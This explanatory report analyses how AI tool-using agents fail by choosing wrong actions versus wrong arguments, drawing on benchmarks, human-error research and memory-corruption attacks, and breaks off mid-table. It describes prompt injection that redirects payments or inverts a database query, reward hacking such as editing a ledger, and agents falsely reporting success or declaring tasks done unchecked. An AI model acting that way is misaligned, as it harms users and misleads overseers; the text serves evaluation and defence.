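# Wrong arguments and wrong actions as two distinct failures of AI agents

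## The parts of an agent's action and the ways each can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop, for example to send email, edit files, search the web or move money. Each call names a tool and supplies the details it needs. The agent may pick an operation that the task does not call for, or it may pick the right operation but give it the wrong recipient, amount or file. Researchers in human error and computer security used versions of this distinction long before language models could take actions.

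### The agent loop and the tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the values the tool accepts. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the resulting cycle. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a structured request containing a tool name and a set of values. The application, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then uses to produce its next step. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. The model never receives the code behind a tool.

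Each such request is a tool call. A tool's parameters are the slots it defines, and the arguments are the values the agent puts in them. For example, a payment tool might be defined as `send_money(recipient, amount, memo)`, which has three parameters. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The agent calls a tool that reads email, finds invoice 118 from Reed Plumbing for $120, and then calls `send_money`.

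| Second call | Result |
|---|---|
| `send_money("Reed Plumbing", 120, "Invoice 118")` | Correct |
| `send_money("Reed Plumbing", 1200, "Invoice 118")` | Wrong-argument error |
| `delete_email("Invoice 118")` | Wrong-action error |

In a wrong-argument error, the agent takes the kind of step the task calls for but gets at least one value wrong. In a wrong-action error, it uses a tool or takes a kind of step that the task does not call for. Which error has occurred depends on the task as well as the tool's name. If the user had asked only whether the invoice looked right, the first call in the table would be a wrong-action error even though all three arguments were correct. When the task is to pay the invoice, an agent that reads it and then ends its run without paying also makes a wrong-action error, because stopping is a step it can take at every turn. The distinction also depends partly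 on tool design. If a bank offered a separate tool for each payee, choosing the wrong recipient would be a wrong-action error instead of a wrong-argument error.

Classifications of ordinary agent failures already make this distinction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of such failures, cites one that lists choosing the wrong tool separately from missing or invented parameters.

Automatic checks on the form of a call catch some of these errors. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, requires the software that runs a tool to validate every input, and gives a badly formatted date and an out-of-range value as examples of what validation should reject. Such a check would reject a payment with no recipient but accept a payment of $1,200, because 1,200 is a valid amount. The check can't detect that the amount is wrong for this invoice and this request,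 because the schema doesn't contain them.

### What makes a call corrupted

An action or an argument counts as corrupted when it differs from what the task authorizes, whether the cause is a plain mistake, an attacker, the agent's training or a bad instruction. If the instruction is at fault, the standard is the task the user meant to set, regardless of the wording the agent received.

Besides plain mistakes, there are four named sources of corruption. One is prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the text makes the agent act against its user's intent. A line hidden in the plumber's email might contain an instruction to forward the user's contacts, or only a different account for the payment.

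Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to track. An agent scored on how many invoices the ledger shows as paid could learn to edit the ledger, or to pay one cent on each invoice.

A specification error is a fault or gap in what the agent was told to do or trained to maximize. For example, "deal with the plumber's invoice" doesn't specify whether to pay it. Even "pay the plumber" is unclear about the amount if two invoices are outstanding.

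In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. For example, an agent trained only on genuine invoices might learn to pay every invoice it receives, and would then pay forged ones just as promptly and accurately.

The planted line in the email can produce either of the two errors, and so can the badly chosen score. Someone who knows why a call went wrong therefore still has to find out which part was wrong.

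### Wrong objects, slips and mistakes

Safety analysts who study human work have long distinguished the two parts of an action. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), analysts break a job into small steps and check each step against a fixed list of ways it could fail. The list in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of a surgical procedure on the windpipe, includes "Wrong object, right action", which corresponds to a wrong-argument error, and "Wrong action, right object", which corresponds to a wrong-action error. Another entry covers both errors at once.

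The mix of errors depends on the task. For *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022) watched staff at three English pharmacies for 12 hours, broke the dispensing task into steps, and had seven experienced pharmacists apply the SHERPA list to them. The pharmacists identified 88 potential errors, of which fourteen involved the wrong object and only two the wrong action. These are errors they thought possible, not errors that happened. Dispensing is also a routine whose steps hardly vary, so it leaves less room for choosing a wrong action than an agent has with fifty tools and an open-ended request.

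Omissions were a larger group than either, with 19 omitted checks and 15 omitted actions. An agent that pays an invoice without first comparing it with the order makes the same sort of error, and nobody would find it by inspecting the payment call alone.

Psychologists made a second distinction, between slips and mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He set aside errors in choosing goals or making decisions, where people do what they intended but should have intended something else. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls these mistakes, meaning that the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. *What do family physicians consider an error?* recounts how medicine adopted the two categories as errors of execution and errors of planning.

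Part of Norman's theory of action resembles a tool call. Memory structures called schemas control each skilled action, and a higher schema sets off lower ones by passing them "particular values that the variables of the schemas must assume". Whether an error is a slip or a mistake does not depend on whether the value or the action is wrong. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, in Reason's example, while a physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, yet both prescriptions have the wrong number in the same place. A slip can also produce the wrong action, as in William James's report, repeated by Norman, of absent-minded people who went to their bedrooms to dress for dinner and got into bed.

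The slip and the mistake differ in where the error arose, while SHERPA's two entries differ in which part of the action shows it. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. The user may have hit the wrong key, picked up the wrong receipt or inflated the expenses on purpose. Similarly, if an agent's log records an incorrect amount of 1,200, we can identify a wrong-argument error, but we can't tell from the number whether the model misread the invoice, dropped a decimal point or took the figure from an attacker.

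### Control flow and data in computer security

A running program keeps two kinds of data in memory. Control data, such as the address a function should return to, determine which instruction runs next. Non-control data are everything else, such as names, settings, amounts and permissions. A memory bug may let an attacker overwrite either kind. When Chen, Xu and colleagues wrote *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005), most attacks overwrote control data to make the program jump to code the attacker chose, and most defences aimed to prevent that jump. The researchers set out to do equal damage without changing control data.

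One of their targets was WU-FTPD, a file-transfer server. To open a data connection, the server briefly needs the rights of the system's administrator, whose user number is 0. It calls `seteuid(0)` to take on those rights, sets an option on the connection, and calls `seteuid` again with the logged-in user's number to give the rights up. Chen and colleagues logged in as an ordinary user, Alice, whose number might be 109, and used a bug to overwrite the stored number with 0. The server still made the same calls in the same order, and only the argument to the last one was wrong, but that left the server with an administrator's rights. Alice could then download the system's user file, add an entry giving herself permanent control, and upload it again.

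Protecting control flow does nothing against this, because the attack introduces no foreign code and leaves the sequence of system calls normal. Some monitors also learned which argument values were typical. Chen and colleagues expected these to detect some data attacks, but not the one on WU-FTPD unless the monitor also took control flow into account. The server's source code contains `seteuid(0)` in 18 places, so 0 is a normal value for that function and is wrong only at the one step where the server is supposed to give up its rights.

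Hu, Shinde and colleagues showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* that such attacks can do more than change a user number or leak a password. They can be Turing-complete, meaning that an attacker can use them to carry out any computation an ordinary program could. The attack uses a loop in the victim's own code that contains instructions to add, copy or compare values. The bug lets the attacker change the pointers that tell those instructions where in memory to work. By supplying new pointers on each pass, the attacker chooses which data the instructions act on, and a long enough series of passes amounts to a new program, even though execution never leaves a path that the original code permits. Of nine real programs, eight contained the pieces needed to simulate arbitrary computation, and Hu and colleagues confirmed for two of them that the pieces could make up a Turing-complete attack.

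Data-only attacks do take more work. Chen and colleagues needed detailed knowledge of each server, and they failed to build an attack on the mail program Sendmail because they didn't know it well enough. They thought attackers would make the effort once defences had blocked the easier attacks. Twenty years later, Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, found that data-only attacks still bypass commercially deployed protections, and that the proposed remedies are too slow, too hard to fit to existing systems or too narrow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Non-Control Security-Critical Data in Program Binaries with a Deep Neural Model*, describe a more basic obstacle. Control data are easy to recognize in any program by their type and the instructions that use them, but whether another variable is critical depends on what the program is for.

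Corrupted data can also lead to a wrong action. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that stores whether a user has logged in. An attacker who changes that value from false to true makes the program take its privileged branch, which is a legitimate path but one that should not run for this user.

Security researchers have since applied the terms "control flow" and "data flow" to agents. *AgentSys* (2026) divides the effects of prompt injection into control-flow manipulation, which leads the agent to use unintended tools, and data-flow manipulation, which alters tool arguments. It notes that one attack may do both. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) classes injection through retrieved content only as control-flow hijacking, which is too narrow. In a case that *SPA* (2026) describes, the agent follows the user's intended steps in order but sends the money to a bank account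 the attacker chose, without any planted instruction.

The comparison with ordinary software is limited because a model receives its instructions and the material the agent retrieves in one context, with no enforced boundary between them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, liken the instructions to code and the retrieved material to non-executable data. In a conventional program the code fixes which value goes where, but *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that every input to a language model can influence the output to some extent. A false account number in an email might therefore change one argument, or change which tool the agent calls next.

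A rule that allowed only `send_money` after `read_email` would have stopped the agent from deleting the invoice in the example above, but it would have let the $1,200 payment through. The server has the same problem, but that comparison can't show how often agents make each kind of error or what would catch it. We need evidence from agents themselves to answer that and to determine whether wrong actions and wrong arguments need different tests, detectors and oversight.

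## Where the line between action and argument falls

In the plumber example, overpaying the invoice and deleting it are easy to tell apart because each uses a different tool. If the developer had built the tools differently, both could have counted as the same kind of failure. To see how, we need a stricter definition of each kind.

### Definitions and the failure rate

At a given point in a task, let `(f*, a*)` be the intended call, where `f*` is the tool the task calls for and `a*` is its full set of arguments, and let `(f, a)` be the call the agent makes. A wrong-action error is a call with `f ≠ f*`, and a wrong-argument error is a call with `f = f*` and `a ≠ a*`. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two conditions to separate two kinds of attack on agents.

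A call to the wrong tool with absurd argument values counts only as a wrong-action error, because there are no correct values to compare them with. For example, if the agent should have called `delete_email` but called a payment tool instead, the amount it entered can't be checked, because `delete_email` has no amount parameter. Stopping counts as another option for `f`, one that takes no arguments. Every step is therefore either correct or has exactly one of the two errors.

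The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible call given the history, meaning everything in the agent's context so far. We can factor it:

`P(f, a | history) = P(f | history) × P(a | f, history)`

This is an identity of probability theory, so it doesn't show the order in which a model makes its choices. It would hold even if an agent chose the recipient first and then looked for a tool that reaches them.

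A call succeeds only if the tool is right and the arguments are right too, so the failure rate is

`P(failure) = 1 − P(right f) × P(right a | right f)`

`P(failure) = P(wrong f) + P(right f) × P(wrong a | right f)`

To get the second line from the first, write 1 as `P(wrong f) + P(right f)` and collect the terms that contain `P(right f)`.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls. Ten use the wrong tool, and nine of the other 90 have a wrong argument value, so the failure rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. The nine wrong-argument errors are 9% of all calls but 10% of the calls that used the right tool, and the second figure better measures how well the agent fills in values. An agent that chose the wrong tool half the time and had the same 10% rate on the rest would make five wrong-argument errors in 100 calls. If the original agent always chose the right tool and kept its 10% rate, its wrong-argument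 errors would rise from nine to ten.

The more parameters a tool has, the more likely an agent is to get at least one of them wrong. An agent that gets each value right 98% of the time, independently of the others, fills in a five-parameter tool correctly only about 90% of the time.

### The same failures through one shell tool

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Suppose the developer replaces all the agent's tools with one, `shell(command)`, whose only parameter is a line of text. To pay the plumber, the agent should now call `shell("send_money 'Reed Plumbing' 120 'Invoice 118'")`. If it mistakenly calls `shell("delete_email 'Invoice 118'")`, it has still used the right tool, because there is no other. The developer could also do the opposite and offer a separate tool, with no parameters, for every complete operation, such as `pay_reed_plumbing_120_for_invoice_118`.

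If the agent behaves identically in all three cases, and all ten of its wrong-tool failures were calls rather than decisions to stop, the counts are as follows.

| Interface | Wrong-action errors | Wrong-argument errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tools with parameters | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| One shell tool | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| One tool per complete operation | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The same emails disappear and the same wrong payments go out whichever interface the agent uses. The total number of failures depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the split between wrong actions and wrong arguments also depends on the interface.

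Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, face this choice whenever they define what an agent can do. Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, studied agents that choose from a short list of actions, each with its own continuous parameters. A robot footballer might kick with a certain force towards a certain point, or run at a certain speed. In the notation used here, the set of everything such an agent can do is

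`A = {(f, a) : f is on the list of actions, a is a permitted setting of f's parameters}`

and the agent picks `f` and then `a`, with the same two factors as above.

In one experiment by Masson and colleagues, a striker had to shoot past a goalkeeper. The action was originally `shoot-goal(h)`, where `h` is a position along the goal line. The best shot goes to the keeper's left or right, so the best value of `h` jumps between the two sides as the striker moves. Masson and colleagues replaced the action with two, `shoot-goal-left` and `shoot-goal-right`, which made the policy simpler to represent. This changed a shot to the wrong side from a wrong-argument error into a wrong-action error.

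*Hybrid Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2019) describes ways to remove the split between action and argument. A designer can divide the continuous parameters into discrete values and treat every combination as a separate action, but this loses fine control and often produces a very long list of actions. A designer can also represent the choice of action as additional continuous numbers, but this makes the space harder to search. These two approaches roughly match the bottom and middle rows of the table, respectively.

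### Real agents with fewer tools

The invented example holds behaviour fixed, but real agents behave differently when their tools change. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) offered the same operations through four interfaces, with 8 to 10 tools, four tools, two tools or one. In its smart-home example, the largest set has separate tools such as `set_device` and `read_sensor`. With two tools, one for reading and one for control, the agent specifies the operation in a parameter called `action`. With one tool, `smart_home`, the tool's name does not indicate the operation. Nine models small enough to run on local hardware attempted 81 tasks, three times per interface.

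| Tools offered | Tool-selection score | Argument accuracy | Tasks completed | Runs with no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 42% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 49% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 42% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 36% | 28.2% |

The tool-selection score combines the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference solution with the share of the reference solution's calls that the agent made. It is only 0.63 even when there is just one tool to select. In many runs the model made no call, and in others it used a tool name from elsewhere. Omitting a call is therefore a wrong-action error that can occur even when one tool does everything.

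The argument figures are harder to interpret. Paschalides and colleagues count the arguments of a missing call as wrong, so one omission lowers both the action and argument scores. The reference solutions also differ between interfaces. A solution that needs eight calls with the largest tool set can need only three with four tools. Some of the apparent doubling in argument accuracy may therefore come from a change in which arguments the agent had to supply. The drop in completed tasks with one tool, however, is a real change in behaviour.

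Stronger models can gain from having a shell instead of a catalogue of typed tools. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested this swap in *Is Bash All You Need?* with two large models, Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5, on simulated office work. Scores rose by 22 to 25 percentage points on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a software company, and by 5 to 7 points on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. On TheAgentCompany, the median shell call contained four commands. If three were right and the fourth deleted the wrong folder, a scorer that checks only the tool and its argument would record one wrong-argument error.

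A scorer can still tell wrong functions from wrong arguments when a model works through a shell, if it checks the function calls that the command runs. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models the same functions in two forms. In one, the model requested each function separately. In the other, it wrote a script that called the functions and ran it with a single shell command. One such script called a function to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and another to find the area of a square with side 5. Each function printed its own name and the values it received, so the scorer could check functions and arguments just as it did for separate requests.

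This worked because Patel and colleagues wrote the functions to report on themselves, which ordinary commands don't do. The method also exposed a failure that is neither a wrong action nor a wrong argument. Three older models wrote the characters for a line break where the script needed a real one, so the script crashed before it called any function. Those models scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts than with separate requests.

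### Code, free text and flags

The line blurs even without a shell when an argument is itself a set of instructions. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared agents that call tools one at a time with agents that write a program to make all the calls. The program-writing agents used fewer tokens and less time, and usually did the task about as well. They did worse on some tasks that drew on three servers, typically because the program lacked a branch for some condition. An agent working step by step could notice the condition and recover. If errors are classified by tool name, the missing branch is a wrong-argument error, because the agent called the right tool (the one that runs programs) with a faulty program.

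Their security tests include a sharper case. A user asked a database agent for everyone with access to door C. A planted instruction, which the agent read while finding out what tools it had, led it to write a query for every door except C. The agent ran the query and reported success. It used the right tool and table, and its only error was writing "not equal" instead of "equal". In the tool call, that is about one wrong character in a text argument. But in the query language, a comparison is an operation that takes its own values, so we can ask again, within the query, whether the action or the argument was wrong.

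Free text raises a similar problem. Suppose the user asks the agent to acknowledge the plumber's invoice, and the agent's email also offers to pay double for faster work. `send_email` was the right tool and only the body was wrong, yet making an offer is a different act from acknowledging an invoice. Free text also has no single correct value, so `a ≠ a*` can't simply mean that two strings differ. Someone has to judge whether the difference matters to the task.

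The Unix command `rsync` copies files from one folder to another. With the flag `--delete`, a short option added to the command, it also removes anything in the destination that the source lacks. An agent asked to add this month's invoices to an archive could use the right command on the right two folders and still erase every earlier month by including `--delete`.

### Missing, extra and misordered calls

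The definitions above compare one call with one intended call. A run contains many calls, so a scorer must first decide which intended call to compare each one with. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, pairs them so that as many as possible match. Its user can define a match as having the same tool name and arguments, or only the same name.

The rule for matching calls changes the error count. If a scorer requires an exact match, it can't pair a $1,200 payment with the expected $120 payment, so it counts one omitted payment and one extra payment, which look like two wrong-action errors. If it matches by name alone, it pairs the two payments and can record a single wrong-argument error. To apply the definitions correctly, a scorer should pair calls by name and only then compare their values.

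Omitting a needed call is a wrong-action error. Strictly speaking, so is making an unneeded one, but an extra lookup rarely does as much damage as an extra purchase. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a scorer that does not penalize most unneeded lookups but penalizes every unjustified change to a customer's cart.

An agent can also make every expected call with the correct arguments but in the wrong order. If it pays an invoice before reading it, a scorer that ignores order will miss the error. Judged turn by turn, the payment is a wrong-action error, because the agent should have read the invoice at that point. However, requiring a fixed order would unfairly penalize agents that do independent steps in a different sequence. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) therefore requires one step to precede another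 only where the later step depends on the earlier one.

Many tasks have more than one correct next call, so we can replace the single intended call with a set `C` of acceptable calls. A wrong-action error is then a call whose tool appears nowhere in `C`, and a wrong-argument error is a call whose tool appears in `C` but not with those arguments. We have to judge the arguments together. If the user owes $120 on invoice 118 and $80 on invoice 121 and wants both paid, either payment is acceptable as the next call, but a payment of $80 labelled "Invoice 118" is a wrong-argument error, even though each value appears in an acceptable call.

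*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) applies this idea to whole runs. For each task, it specifies acceptable sequences of calls, which can branch and include some steps in any order. A well-formed call counts as misuse if it doesn't fit the beginning of any acceptable sequence, given what the agent has found so far. The trial used one very small model that solved no tasks, so the paper is more useful for this definition than for its results.

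Scoring against a single reference answer would mislabel many calls. In the tasks that Kamiński and colleagues built from recorded runs on live servers, 15.5% of 4,651 required tool effects could come from two or more interchangeable tools, and one could come from twelve. A scorer with a single `f*` would report a wrong-action error whenever the agent picked one of the other interchangeable tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four families of tool-use benchmark and disagreed with 92. One of several causes was that the benchmarks rejected valid alternatives.

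### The case that the line is an artefact

A sceptic could conclude that agents simply succeed or fail, and that the split between wrong actions and wrong arguments describes only their tools. A property of behaviour shouldn't change when the behaviour doesn't, but the shell example shows that this classification can. Designers draw the boundary for their own convenience. One of the catalogues that Mak and colleagues used has a separate tool called `owncloud_delete_file`, so an unwanted file deletion would count as a wrong action. The other has a single `calendar` tool that takes the operation as an argument, so an unwanted calendar operation would count as a wrong argument. The split also doesn't track harm. An unnecessary search wastes a few seconds, while one wrong account number can lose the whole payment.

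This argument is right about comparisons between interfaces. "Agents mostly get arguments wrong" is neither true nor false unless we specify which tools the agents had. But the argument doesn't show that the distinction is useless. A given set of tools determines where the line between action and argument falls, and that line has practical consequences. For example, a rule that permits `send_money` without restricting its arguments permits every recipient and every amount.

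Some boundaries also reflect the task. The goalkeeper in the football experiment divides the good shots into two separate regions, whatever the designer calls them. $120 and $1,200 lie on a scale, with smaller errors in between, but nothing lies between paying an invoice and deleting it. If the test is whether there are intermediate options, a wrong recipient resembles a wrong action more than a wrong amount does, since no payee is halfway between Reed Plumbing and a stranger. This test doesn't restore the original line between action and argument, but it shows that there are real differences on which a line could be based.

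### Classifying by effect, decision or plan

At least three schemes can classify errors without relying on the tool's name. Each can be tested on the shell agent's 19 faulty command lines, which a good scheme should sort into ten wrong actions and nine wrong arguments. The table adds the harder cases from above.

| Failure through the shell | By tool name | By effect | By decision | By plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
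| Deletes the invoice email instead of paying | Argument | Action | Action | Action |
| Pays $1,200 instead of $120 | Argument | Argument | Argument | Argument |
| Copies files with an unwanted `--delete` | Argument | Action | Depends on the reason | Action |
| Runs the inverted database query | Argument | Not visible | Argument | Argument |
| Pays without checking the invoice | Either | Not visible | Action | Action |

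We can classify errors by their effect, meaning what changed in the world. If the task didn't call for that kind of change, the agent took a wrong action. If it did, but the object or amount is wrong, the agent used a wrong argument. This method separates deletion from overpayment regardless of how the agent wrote the command, so it counts using the `--delete` flag as a deletion. But it reproduces the counts of 10 and 9 only if all ten wrong actions changed something. When an agent searches the calendar instead of paying, there is no change to classify.

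An agent can appear to succeed by doing nothing. In a case Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the benchmark's expected result was an unchanged database.

Someone also has to observe the effects. Kamiński and colleagues score agents on effects, including forbidden ones such as destructive writes, but they infer most of them from the agent's tool calls and their arguments. This works for a set of distinct tools, but a shell would need much more elaborate rules. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors the files and network connections that each command touches, because even simple commands can have unpredictable effects.

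Classifying by decision means asking whether the agent chose the wrong action or the wrong target for it. Deleting the email is a wrong action whether the agent expresses it as a tool name or as text in a shell command. Mak and colleagues offer some evidence that such categories carry over between interfaces. They had a language model assign each failed run one root cause, such as an omitted requirement or a guessed value, and found that the causes varied more between the two benchmarks than between the interfaces. On TheAgentCompany, however, agents with typed tools failed mainly through incomplete work or trouble with access, while agents with a shell most often declared a task finished without checking it.

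The weakness of this scheme is that a log records calls but not the decisions behind them, which have to be inferred. An agent may add `--delete` because it wrongly decided to clear the archive, or because it copied a familiar command without considering the flag, and the command line is the same in both cases. An agent may also delete the plumber's email because it mistook the invoice for a duplicate, so a false belief about a detail led to the wrong operation.

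A classification by plan starts from a description of the task that mentions no tools: find the latest invoice, check it against the order, pay the stated amount to the plumber. The scorer translates each command into one of these steps, or into a step that isn't on the list, and applies the definitions to the steps. If the translation is right, all 19 shell failures return to their original classes. A call with four commands becomes four steps, each judged separately. The missing check also shows up, whereas in the shell it can be hard to see and its class depends on how many calls the agent should have used. Leaving out the check makes the argument wrong if the agent should have checked and paid in one command line, but it is a wrong action if the agent should have checked in a separate call first.

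Classifying errors against a plan again depends on how finely its steps are divided. If the only step is "deal with the invoice", then deleting, overpaying and forgetting to check are all wrong ways of doing the right thing, as they were with the single shell tool. If the plan lists "pay Reed Plumbing" and "pay Hill Electrical" as different steps, a wrong recipient becomes a wrong action. Classifying by effect has the same problem, since someone must decide whether sending money to a supplier and sending it to a stranger are the same kind of change. Unlike tool names, though, a list of steps or effects can stay the same for every interface, so we can compare an agent that has sixty tools with one that has a shell. Whoever counts the failures has to fix that list before looking at them, or they could reclassify an error just by renaming a step.

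## How tool-use benchmarks count the two errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so its designers decide in advance what counts as a wrong action or a wrong argument, and different designers have decided differently. In studies of agents not under attack, wrong arguments account for about 5% of failures in one study and up to 55% in another. Some of this gap reflects real differences between agents and tasks, but much of it comes from how researchers count errors.

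### Matching calls against a reference

The most direct method compares the agent's call with a reference call, without running either. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, scores single calls this way. A program splits the model's output into a tool name, parameter names and values. It checks that the tool name is right, every required parameter is present, the model hasn't invented any parameters, and each value has the right type and is on a list of acceptable values. For the plumber's invoice, the list for `memo` might include both "Invoice 118" and "118", while the list for `amount` would contain only 120.

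This method distinguishes the two errors because the program checks the name and the values separately. It would also catch the $1,200 payment, which a schema check alone would miss. However, someone has to write a reference for every call and anticipate every acceptable variation, which is practical only for short tasks with few sensible solutions.

*Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to requests that leave details out. In its benchmark, PTBench, a user might order a hamburger without giving an address, and the model has to find the address in the user's profile. Across 1,083 queries, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo named the right tool 91.8% of the time but got all the parameter values right only 35.2% of the time. Individual values were correct more often, 81% of the time when the query contained the value and 68%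 when only the profile did.

Wrong arguments look far more common than wrong tools in PTBench because of a scoring choice. The benchmark offers equivalent tools on several platforms, such as competing shops, and the model has to pick the platform the user would prefer. GPT-4-turbo did so for only 54.8% of queries. Huang and colleagues score the platform separately from the tool name. If the platform were part of the name, as in `megamart_register_user`, every wrong platform would count as a wrong tool, and its tool accuracy would be at most 55% instead of 92%.

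One of their examples also shows that a reference call can include more than the user requested. A user wants to register an account with a username, password, email address and home location, and doesn't want marketing emails. The reference call also sets the preferred language to French. A model that left the language unset would do everything the user asked but still not match the reference.

### Comparing the final state

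For longer tasks, a scorer can ignore the calls and check what they changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent has a written policy and a database it can reach only through its tools, and a language model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's preferences allow only one outcome. A run passes only if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed.

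In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is to return the right bottle from the right order and refund the right card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look things up in any order and word its replies in any way.

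The drawback of this flexibility is that the score is a single pass or fail. An agent that fails may have called the exchange tool instead (a wrong action), returned the wrong item (a wrong argument), or done nothing. Someone could tell these failures apart by comparing the two databases, but not from the score alone.

Some wrong actions leave no trace in the database. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before processing a return, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can skip this step and still pass.

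Some wrong arguments are also easier to detect than others. The tools reject some of them, such as a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, and the agent can then try again. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 0.46 calls per shop task with a nonexistent identifier, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo made 2.08. These errors don't necessarily affect the final state. The tools don't check some other values, such as the number of bags to charge for. The agent has to work out that number from the airline's free baggage allowance, which depends on the customer's membership and cabin. If the agent gets it wrong, the booking still goes through.

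Later benchmarks have kept this method and made the customers more difficult. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi et al., 2026) has 580 tasks in ten domains, and its reference solutions average 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench. Its simulated customers may be anxious, frustrated or disappointed, and can leave if the agent makes too little progress. A run that ends this way counts as a failure even if every call was correct, so a failed run may contain neither a wrong argument nor a wrong action. Success rates also depend heavily on which model plays the customer. On the same tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 51.9% of runs with one customer model and 78.6% with another.

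### Labelling failed runs

A pass-or-fail score does not separate the two errors, so someone has to read the failed runs and decide what went wrong. Yao and colleagues did this by hand for GPT-4o, using one run for each of the 115 shop tasks. Forty runs failed. Four of them failed because of faulty instructions to the simulated customer, and the other 36 failed because of the agent.

Of these failures, 55% were classed as a wrong argument or wrong information. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent picked the wrong lamp from the inventory. Another 25% were wrong decisions, in which the agent misunderstood the shop's rules. In the remaining 19%, the agent completed only part of the request. For example, a customer asked it to correct the address on all their orders, and it stopped after checking one.

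These categories don't quite match the two errors. "Wrong information" includes telling the customer the wrong total price, which involves no faulty tool call. An unfinished request is a wrong-action error. One of the "wrong decisions" looks more like a wrong argument. The shop allows only one exchange call per order, so the agent has to list every item in that call. A customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent called the right tool with only one of them listed and then could not exchange the other. With only 36 failures, reclassifying a few such cases could change which error is more common.

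Hand labelling is slow, so *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label about 6,900 failures by 20 models. The benchmark has 1,000 research-style tasks that use live software services. Each task offers an average of 15 tools and needs about four of them, but the request doesn't name any. The scorer checks only the final answer, not the tool calls, against a list of facts the answer should contain. If the answer covers less than 75% of those facts, the run fails. The labelling model then receives the run, the missing facts and a reference solution, and picks the main cause from 11 labels.

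The judge attributed 6.9% of failures to calling the right tool with wrong parameters and 9.0% to calling the wrong tool. Bandi and colleagues classed 63.3% as cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding the task, misreading a result or stopping too soon. By this report's definitions, stopping too soon (18.7% of failures) and answering without using any tool (10.5%) are also wrong actions, which brings the total for wrong actions to about 38%.

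The 6.9% is probably too low as well. One cognitive label covers agents that ignore a condition in the request. In its example, an agent should have queried premium units built in 2017 but queried all units from all years, so it called the right tool with the wrong filter. The human reviewers who helped write the tasks used a simpler checklist that classed a wrong query filter as a tool input error. Many of the other cognitive failures, such as averaging the wrong column in the final answer, are neither wrong actions nor wrong arguments.

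Choosing one main cause also hides failures with several causes. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people label each failed run on mathematics problems with every cause that applied, including planning, tool selection and parameters. When irrelevant tools were present or needed ones were missing, tool-selection errors began to occur alongside a wider range of other errors. If an agent picks a poor tool and then misuses it, *TOOLMATH* counts both errors, while MCP-Atlas counts only one.

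### Why the shares disagree

Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the most lopsided result in *ToolWeaver*. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to choose among nearly 47,000 tools, then labelled its failures on tasks of increasing difficulty. The table compares their results with the two other sets of labels.

| Study and agent | Wrong actions | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, 36 failures | 25% wrong decision, 19% unfinished | 55%, including wrong information |
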